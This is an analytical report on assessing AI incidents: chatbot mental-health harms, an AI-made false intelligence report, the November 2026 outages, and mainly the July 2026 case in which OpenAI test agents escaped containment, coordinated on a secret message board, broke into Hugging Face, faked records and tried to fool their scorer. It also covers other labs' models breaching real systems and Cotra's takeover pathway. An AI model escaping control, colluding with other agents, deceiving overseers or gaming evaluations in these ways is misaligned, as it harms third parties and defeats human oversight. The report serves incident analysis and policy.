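Some chatbot users have become delusional or suicidal during long conversations, and some have died. No single event started this, and it affects the products of several companies. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It gave a separate figure of 0.15%, or more than a million people a week, for users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Gomez and colleagues combine the two categories, citing 0.07% as the share of users who show risk factors for "psychosis, mania, or suicidal ideation".

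Neither figure is a count of people harmed by a chatbot. Any group of several hundred million people includes many who are already psychotic or suicidal, and some of them will talk to a chatbot about it. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can say, for a single conversation, whether the harm would have happened without AI.

Comparing large groups of users can show whether one version of a model causes more harm than another. Suppose OpenAI gave two versions of its model to a million randomly chosen users each, and 700 users of one version and 800 of the other showed signs of psychosis or mania. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in a hundred. The comparison would show how much harm the worse version added, but not how much harm the two versions had in common.

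### Two escalations that don't follow from the rules

The results for Grok and for the chatbot users conflict with the criteria. An incident must reach level 4 to escalate on severity. Gomez and colleagues report that neither case reached level 4 in any category of harm, though both scored 3 in several, and that the scale has no way of combining categories. Yet both cases escalated at the severity step, on an "aggregate" severity that the pattern criterion made possible.

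The pattern criterion allows assessors to add up many similar events, so an image that rates 2 or 3 alone could become a 4 when there are millions like it. But the ratings of 3 seem to cover each of the two cases as a whole, with similar events already added up. Getting from several 3s to a 4 would therefore mean combining different kinds of harm, which the criteria don't provide for.

Financial losses are easy to add up. Level 3 on MIT FutureTech's financial scale runs from $1 million to $100 million, so three losses of $50 million together reach level 4, but three losses of $2 million don't. Distress and humiliation have no unit like the dollar, so whether three level 3 harms of that kind amount to level 4 is a matter of opinion.

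Gomez and colleagues probably thought both cases were severe, as regulators did, and used the group assessment to record that. They may well be right, but another team that applied the written rules strictly would have issued only alerts for these two cases, leaving three escalations out of ten instead of five. An explicit rule, such as escalating any incident that scores 3 in at least three categories, would be easier to defend. Someone could then check how many ordinary incidents it would also escalate.

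### Four faults in the design of reporting rules

Gomez and colleagues use the ten cases to identify four faults that lead reporting rules to miss serious incidents. Several of these faults apply to the EU AI Act and California's SB 53.

The first mistake is waiting for confirmed harm when the danger comes earlier. A developer may see that its model has helped someone with a weapon but not what that person does next, while a hospital may see the victims without knowing about the model. Gomez and colleagues would require a report before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the result. They also note that developers see most early signs but have the least incentive to report them.

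Rules also tend to assess incidents one at a time. Each of Grok's images might have fallen below the reporting threshold, so a company could make millions of them without having to report any. The EU's financial law avoids this by grouping failures that share a cause, but it is hard to decide which failures do. If the cause is "the chatbot agreed too readily with its user", nearly every chatbot incident would fall into one group.

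Some thresholds are too vague to test. A developer can't tell from its logs whether it has breached a law protecting fundamental rights. California's numbers are clear but high, so a breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below them. The financial law has several moderate thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours, and costs above €100,000. These are convenient for banks because they already count clients and costs.

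The last fault is treating a continuing condition as an event. Harm among chatbot users is always present and always international, so a rule triggered by it would always be in force, while a rule that excluded it would miss the problem. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying the way banks handle fraud. A bank expects some losses, sets a limit, and investigates when losses exceed it. AI companies would first have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI counts signs of mental illness. Anthropic studied 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential", which roughly means that a chat could weaken the user's judgement. It found severe cases in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, but they became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

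A tolerance fails to catch a slow increase if each year's normal level becomes the next year's baseline. The space shuttle's engineers made this mistake with the O-rings. Regulators would need to set a fixed tolerance based on how much harm is acceptable, and a sudden change in the rate should be only one of the triggers for an alarm.

### Limits of the study

Ten incidents are too few to show how reliable the criteria are. Even if all ten results were correct, the criteria could still be wrong in about a quarter of cases. It is also unclear what counts as a correct result, because there was no independent list of incidents that deserved escalation. The people who wrote the criteria also applied them, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some steps differently. They propose exercises with outside participants to test this.

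The description of the criteria also leaves some results hard to reproduce. The two Russian cases escalated through a combination of pattern, spread and irreversibility, which isn't one of the two routes to escalation in that description. One entry in the AI Incident Database appears under both cases, so the ten incidents aren't entirely separate.

The study can find dangers that the criteria miss, but it can't measure false alarms, because all ten cases were already prominent and none was a trivial fault that the criteria should have ignored. If the criteria also escalated a fifth of everyday incidents, governments would soon stop reading the reports. Someone could measure the false alarm rate by having assessors apply the criteria to a hundred randomly chosen database entries without knowing how each incident turned out.

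### A Chinese ship and a chatbot

On September 18, 2026, CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The story describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Most AI laws would exclude this incident at the second criterion because it concerns the military.

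*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises the account CNN's sources gave of the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the answer into the standard format, which made it look like any other intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and called off the operation.

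The parts of the story have different amounts of support:

| Claim | Support reported by CNN |
|---|---|
| The military prepared to intercept the ship because of a false report made with AI | Four anonymous people familiar with the episode |
| Armed personnel were getting ready to board | Two of the four |
| The episode "almost started a war" | One |
| What the ship was really carrying | CNN couldn't find out |

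The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency whose report ran in The Straits Times as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Many other outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on CNN, so they add no evidence. Four sources are little better than one if they all heard about the events at the same briefing instead of each seeing them.

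The story grew as it spread. Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, attributed the remark about a war to a single source. On October 1 the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender wrote in the Guardian that no other major outlet had verified CNN's report, but they also wrote that the events "almost got us to armageddon". A day later the news site Slashdot covered their article under the headline *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026). The headline misdated the events, which had happened in the spring, though CNN's story was from September.

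The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* called the near-boarding "merely a misuse of resources" because officials caught the mistake in time. That phrase describes the realized harm. The potential severity was much greater, since the same article says that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident and that such a mistake could start a wider conflict in the wrong circumstances.

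Doubts about CNN's sources affect the estimate less than disagreement about how events would have escalated. Suppose two analysts both accept the story and think there was an even chance that officials would miss the error. The first thinks a boarding would lead to shooting one time in ten, and shooting to war one time in fifty. That gives a 0.1% chance of war (1/2 × 1/10 × 1/50). The second puts those chances at three in ten and one in five, which gives 3%. If both decide there is only a 70% chance that CNN's story is right, their estimates fall to 0.07% and 2.1%. The estimates still differ by a factor of thirty, and better evidence about the ship would hardly narrow that gap.

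A precedent from 1993 can help with those factors. The United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. The comparison is imperfect, because China agreed to the search and the United States wasn't then at war with Iran. Still, the incident shows that false intelligence about a Chinese ship can arise without AI, and that such a confrontation can end peacefully.

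More facts would most improve the estimate of how likely a repeat is. The Maritime Executive reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before and the military has no common procedure for catching them. If five such reports a year got as far as this one, the first analyst should expect a war about once in 200 years and the second about once in seven. If officials looked again because every boarding has to pass a check, that check would probably catch the next error too. If somebody merely had a hunch, the ship was protected only by chance, as the waterworks was when an engineer happened to pass by.

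### The outages of November 2026

With the Chinese ship, the uncertainty is about what happened and what might have followed. In November there was a run of failures that everyone could see, and people disagreed about whether AI had anything to do with them. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press article, list the failures and the explanations given:

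| Date | Organisation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that it began installing in the summer |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network, which grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours |
| November 16 | United Airlines | A system outage |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| November 17 | Apple | An internal update |
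| November 17 | Marriott | A technical issue |
| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | Routine maintenance; the director of national intelligence blamed security patching |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. Microsoft added that AI and AI agents weren't responsible for its outage. That statement doesn't cover the other organisations, but nobody has produced evidence that an AI system caused any of the seven outages. By November 18, The Week had nevertheless run the headline *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (2026).

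The only link to AI that an official has described is indirect. AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and organisations were hurrying to install the patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after being patched, and that this had happened at the NSA. An analyst who counts that outage against AI should also count in its favour any break-in that the patches prevented, since an attacker might otherwise have found the flaws first.

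Whether seven failures in seven days are too many for a coincidence depends on the base rate, which nobody has measured. If outages prominent enough to make the news happen independently and average two a week, seven or more should occur in about one week in 220, so a given year has roughly a 20% chance of including such a week. If the average is three a week, the chance is over 80%. Reporters also look harder once there is a pattern to write about. Without one, few national newspapers would have covered a sign-in problem on a hotel chain's website.

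The list can also grow to include incidents unrelated to the original failures. The article Grantham-Philips and colleagues published on November 19 did not mention a cyberattack. The version updated six days later opened with one, a breach of an unclassified CIA system that became public on November 24. A reader who saw only the later version could easily conclude that hackers caused the outages too, though nothing connects the breach to the outages.

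Each explanation implies a danger of a different size. If the outages were a coincidence, they reveal almost nothing new about AI, though they show how many people one faulty update can affect. If hurried patching caused several of them, more outages will follow as AI finds more flaws, until organisations get better at testing repairs. If AI agents had broken the systems, the danger would be greatest, because the same agents work at thousands of other companies. The patching explanation is the easiest to test. If it is right, outages should become more common in the weeks after a major security alert, mainly at organisations that use the affected software. Microsoft's outage wouldn't count, because the company had begun installing the faulty fix months before the PHP alert.

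## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

OpenAI has confirmed that its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and the agents found a way out of a test environment that it had tried to isolate from the internet. According to the technical report OpenAI published on August 26, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and copied four private collections of code.

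About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, but these agents used it with some of its usual safeguards switched off. These proportions come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

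### What people knew at each stage

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI (2026) took responsibility in a notice on July 21. The reports of August 26 revealed how much OpenAI's staff had seen beforehand.

| Date | What people knew | How they judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nobody grasped the wider implications |
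| June 27 | An alert led responders to agents that were passing messages through a shared internal service and using it to move through the network | On-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue |
| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator control of the service, which had crashed the day before | A security incident; engineers repaired the service and evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | An unidentified AI agent system had taken some of Hugging Face's internal data and credentials, in more than 17,000 recorded actions | Unlike anything Hugging Face had handled before; it told the police |
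| July 21 | The agents were OpenAI's, and seemed to be looking for the answers to a test | "An unprecedented cyber incident" |
| August 26 | About 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack; agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems | A "warning shot" |

The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13, so its known size grew after that only because investigators found more. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Three days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. Axios did not yet know whose agent it was.

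METR's team found more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other in less than a week. OpenAI's first notice had mentioned several models but no message board, and many readers pictured a handful of agents. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, initially assumed that a few had escaped separately or that one had started several helpers. OpenAI's account of the damage also grew. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents had read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, stored in the company's own systems.

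Like Fukushima's first rating, the early descriptions covered only what investigators had confirmed. OpenAI called its July findings preliminary, but the wording "at least two models and an unknown number of agents" would have been more informative.

The 700 agents that joined the attack were a small share of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched on the test. If there were 30,000, just over 2% joined. Most agents never found the message board, but of the 533 that had been using it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

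### The alert of June 27

The decision to let the evaluation continue looks bad in hindsight, but the responders didn't know that agents would attack another company. AI models often cheat on tests, and most cheating harms nobody, so they had some reason to expect that this case would be harmless too.

They could still have asked how likely a serious breach had to be to justify stopping. Suppose stopping the run would have cost $100,000 and had an even chance of preventing a $10 million breach. By the formula for precautions, the threshold is $100,000 ÷ (0.5 × $10 million), or 2%. That seems low, given that the agents were already moving through a network they were not supposed to use. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

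The clues were also scattered, as they were before the September 11 attacks. One team had seen the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not recognize its importance. They treated the break-in as a software fault. Engineers blocked the route the agents had used, replaced the exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which erased the board.

Agents had a new board and a new route to the internet by July 8, a day after evaluations resumed. According to OpenAI's technical report, the research model had been in training while the earlier board existed. The engineers had repaired the service, but the model still tended to look for ways around it. Closing the hole should have ended an ordinary software fault, but this problem came back in a different form, as one would expect from an accident in a complex system or from a capable adversary.

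### What the agents were trying to do

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI said in its July notice that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions, and Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation on July 29.

METR's investigators concluded that this was mostly wrong. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within about four hours the agents had worked out how to generate the code for any task. But they had read a paper about the test and expected an automatic scorer to check how they got the code. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed without attacking anyone.

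The corrected motive makes the incident more worrying because an agent trying to defeat its examiner has a reason to falsify its records, whereas an agent stealing answers has no reason to continue once it has them. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed interest in altering the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records contained faked results, though the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests. Greenblatt adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In one of the most serious cases, an agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description.

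Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Other agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical".

The conditions were unusual. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those were impossible as set. The 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board. Few customers give an AI agent an impossible hacking task and a huge reasoning budget, but people do set impossible tasks by accident. The first message on the earlier board, in May, came from an agent that couldn't find a missing file.

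### Limits of the outside investigation

METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all their data came from July 7 or later. This left out most of the training in which the agents learned their habits, as well as the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

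The agreement also excluded several questions that matter for judging the size of the danger, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose and whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. The investigators were not asked whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is close to asking how severe the incident could have been.

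The records of about 1,300 agents were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These assistants made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators didn't notice the assistants lying, but couldn't rule it out.

They also couldn't run the research model, because OpenAI had locked it away, so they couldn't test whether it would attack again. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes what METR had asked for in July, including running the models involved and searching their training data.

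OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's report. METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to the conclusions was removed. The investigators also acknowledged weighing the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

The counts of agents and messages are the most reliable findings, because they come from a nearly complete copy of the board. The account of motives depends more on what AI assistants selected and summarised. The investigation gives very little evidence of what a later model would do.

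### Five readings of the same event

In late August, Cotra said that, in her personal view, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", with the cheating known six months earlier as the starting point. OpenAI called it a warning shot "for us and for the world". In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), law professor Kate Klonick quotes Dan Guido, of the security firm Trail of Bits, calling it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Klonick argues that OpenAI presented its own carelessness as proof of its models' power, and that this kind of hype leads lawmakers to the wrong remedies. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, said that people who dismissed the attack were in denial.

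| | Compares the incident with | Interests |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Earlier cases of AI cheating | Works for METR, which studies such dangers but needs AI companies' cooperation |
| OpenAI | The first accidents of a technology that will soon be more powerful | Plans to sell shares to the public; faces lawmakers and state investigators |
| Guido | Ordinary security failures | Works for a firm that sells security expertise |
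| Klonick | Companies that cut corners and boast about their products | Studies technology regulation, so the remedies Klonick prefers are also a professional subject |
| Newton | Earlier misbehaviour in laboratories; climate change denial | Has a fiancé at Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, as the column discloses |

These interests don't show that any of the readings is wrong. Guido's reading has the most direct evidence. OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. When it later tested models with the instructions and software that customers use, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. OpenAI also found that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The company had studied the attack by then, so this finding is weaker evidence about what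 its July monitors would have caught. *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, by the security executive McKerchar, reaches a similar conclusion to Guido's, arguing that long-established security practices still decide the outcome.

A containment failure explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried to. Most software would not have tried to leave the same badly sealed environment. Better containment would deal with the danger, as Guido's comparison suggests, only while it improves as quickly as the models do.

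Klonick goes further, writing that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". Later evidence only partly supports this, since the agents had no direct internet access and got out through previously unknown flaws. The evidence better supports Klonick's view that the company was to blame. Four weeks after Klonick wrote, the public learned that staff had let the evaluation continue after the June alert.

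The charge of hype is less plausible. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders shut down 311 storage areas that agents had been using to exchange messages. OpenAI's notice the next day left this out, although a society of cooperating agents would have made the story far more dramatic. OpenAI may have wanted to look less careless, or may not yet have understood what it had found. Either way, its first account made the incident look smaller than it was. The company also paused some training and delayed its next model, which were expensive steps to take for publicity.

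Klonick's point about remedies doesn't depend on the hype. The day after OpenAI's notice, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. But OpenAI could already have stopped the evaluation on June 27 and chose not to, and in July it didn't know there was anything to stop. Outside audits and a duty to report such incidents would address those failures more directly than a shutdown requirement, and the bill does include a reporting duty.

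Newton is right that the attack wasn't a marketing stunt. The company lost control of its agents and took days to notice, and the victim went to the police. But most of the people Newton responds to are anonymous social network users. Guido and Klonick accept that the attack happened and disagree about its cause, so "denial" doesn't describe their position.

Newton also points to OpenAI's safety policy, which calls for a halt to development if a model reaches a "critical" level of hacking ability. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In the attack, the models showed this skill against a few systems. This is strong evidence that they were approaching the threshold, but it doesn't establish that they could do the same to many systems. In August OpenAI said its next models, the Astra class, might have critical abilities.

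People have also argued about the mild outcome. In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun noted that the same abilities help defenders. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* compares people who found the small amount of damage reassuring to a patient who learns of an early cancer and decides it can't be serious because the first symptom is a mild cough. The comparison shows that a mild start needn't mean a mild danger. But doctors know how cancers develop from many thousands of patients, and nobody has such records for rogue AI agents. The mild outcome is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

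OpenAI uses the phrase "warning shot" more precisely than most people do. It warns that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can now get around technical controls, cooperate through forbidden channels and take dangerous actions that nobody ordered. The July events showed all of this directly. Nate Soares used the same phrase in July for a much larger claim, that people should stop making AI smarter, and someone can accept OpenAI's claim without accepting his.

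### Halfway to a takeover

Cotra's "more than 50% of the way" describes how far the incident was along the path to a takeover, not how likely a takeover is. It covers the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their aims were and how much they deceived. Six months earlier, the typical public case was a single agent editing the tests it had to pass. Seven hundred agents attacking a company is a huge change, but nobody knows how much further a takeover would be on the same scale.

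The starting point is also uncertain. Cotra compares an extreme case from inside an AI company with cases that had become public by early 2026. If companies had worse cases at the time and did not disclose them, the jump was smaller than it looks.

Cotra also describes how a takeover might follow. Agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, avoid discovery, and recruit newer models. The company hands more of its work to these AIs, and governments come to depend on them too. If each of these five steps had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have a probability of about 3%. The 50% figure is invented, and at 10% per step the probability would be 1 in 100,000.

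Some evidence from July makes the first step look harder. The agents depended on computing power that OpenAI supplied for the test. Early on July 12, a large share of their runs ended at once, including those of the attack's main coordinators, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. METR couldn't find out why the runs ended. The agents also left their plans on a board that staff could read.

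Other evidence supports Cotra. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found credentials that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of the shared service. The operation could therefore outlast the agents that began it. Cotra also argues that the agents made little effort to hide from people only because they were preoccupied with the automatic scorer.

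Cotra expected agents to be able to set up a lasting hidden operation within about six months, by the end of February 2027. An AI company could test this by letting agents try it in a sealed copy of the company's systems. Waiting for a real case would be a poor test because a successful operation would be hidden.

### How the scales rate the attack

Applied to the published facts, the scales described earlier give very different ratings:

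| Scale | Rating | What the rating depends on |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, physical harm | 1 | Nobody was hurt |
| MIT, privacy | 1 or 2 | Whether the stolen data identified people |
| MIT, financial loss | Probably 2 or 3 | Whether repairs, investigations and OpenAI's delays count as losses |
| EU AI Act | Probably not a serious incident | No death, serious harm or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
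| California's SB 53 | Arguable | Whether the agents deceived their developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Anything from 1 to 4 | Whether the rater looks at where the agents started or at what they did |
| METR | High for overreach, lower for deception, at the top of neither | Whether the agents resisted people who were investigating them |

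The Institute for Security and Technology's Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests. The OpenAI test stopped being controlled when the agents reached a company that had not agreed to take part. A rater who goes by the original setting could still choose Level 1, because OpenAI started the agents in a controlled evaluation with safeguards off.

A rater who judges by behaviour could choose Level 4, which mentions three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, and systems that undermine safety mechanisms. The agents took access they had not been given, faked some of their records, and secretly worked to defeat the scorer while appearing to do their tasks. These acts arguably count as three indicators, namely unauthorized resource acquisition, deception and scheming. The theft from Hugging Face counts as measurable harm.

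The incident fits Level 3 best. The agents' behaviour became more sophisticated and better coordinated between May and July, which is one of the criteria for Level 3. Level 4 begins when people can no longer reverse the situation, and Hugging Face rebuilt its servers and replaced its credentials, although nobody can undo the copying of data. A rater could avoid much of the confusion by publishing the setting and the behaviour separately, as "began in a test, reached real systems, several indicators".

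Whether California's law covers the incident depends on whether the agents used deception. They were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and lawyers could argue over whether that counts as deceiving the company that runs it. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably wouldn't apply, because ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception. The 15-day reporting deadline is also long for an event like this. If the 15 days had started with the June 27 alert, the report would have been due on July 12, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face.

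All these ratings leave out what stopped the attack. Hugging Face's security team detected the agents and cut off their access on July 13, while OpenAI didn't learn that its agents were responsible until July 20. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that a similar delay could have done more harm if the target had been a bank or a hospital. The only safeguard known to have worked was Hugging Face's own, so a less watchful victim would have been in more danger than the harm to Hugging Face suggests.

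### What other companies found

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test runs, and on July 30 Anthropic reported that it had found three break-ins. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says they involved six runs, and OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates them to between April and July. CyberScoop reports that two of the three victims had not noticed the break-ins.

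The three Claude models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Mythos 5 noticed the signs but convinced itself to dismiss them. The newest, an internal test model, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped once it realised that the system had nothing to do with its test (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

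Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular, a company that runs security tests for Meta, had accidentally given a model internet access. Fortune (2026) quotes Meta comparing the model's behaviour to the other companies' cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, after the testers had deliberately given it access.

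Google had three cases too. It knew about them in July but disclosed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked in September (Willison, 2026). Google said it had not disclosed them earlier because its model had done no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company, but by that standard near misses would never become public.

When only OpenAI and Anthropic had reported cases, Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". Meta and Google have since reported cases too, which strengthens the evidence for a pattern, but the disclosures aren't fully independent. Anthropic's and Meta's models both got out through environments that Irregular had set up, so their disclosures count as little more than one case when judging containment. They are still separate evidence about behaviour, because models trained by different companies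 both went on to break into real systems.

This supports Guido's view of how agents get out, and it shows that OpenAI's models aren't the only ones willing to attack. Encouragingly, Google's model and Anthropic's newest one stopped on their own, so developers may be able to train models to do so reliably.

None of these disclosures describes an attack by hundreds of agents. Anthropic's six runs were among 141,006 it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, about 1 in 43 joined the attack on Hugging Face, a rate more than 500 times as high. The tests differed in many ways, and OpenAI's research model was unusually persistent. But OpenAI's agents also had a place to recruit each other, which most agents in the other tests lacked.

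### Whether cheating spreads between agents

The recruiting was sometimes organised. METR found that one of the board's main coordinators appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that could ruin those agents' own tasks.

Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, partly to help the others. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. We can't tell from these cases how much of the misbehaviour came from agents influencing one another, because many were already looking for a way to cheat when they found the board.

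Even so, the 700 attackers are not 700 independent signs of a dangerous model, because a few agents may have started the attack and the rest followed. In that case, the typical agent would be less dangerous than the number suggests, and a large group would be more dangerous. Suppose 1 agent in 1,000 would start cheating unprompted. Among 10,000 isolated agents, about ten would cheat. If all 10,000 could see those ten and 40% followed, about 4,000 would cheat. A company that tested its agents one at a time would find the rate of 1 in 1,000 and expect about ten cheaters in a group of 10,000.

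Contagion would also make OpenAI's hundredfold reduction less reassuring. In the same example, if each agent were a hundred times less likely to start cheating on its own, there would still be a one in ten chance that at least one of the 10,000 did. If the others were still as ready to follow, that one agent could lead thousands to cheat. Researchers could measure contagion by giving the same hard tasks to two large groups of agents in a sealed network, one with a shared message board and one without, and comparing how many in each group try to break out.
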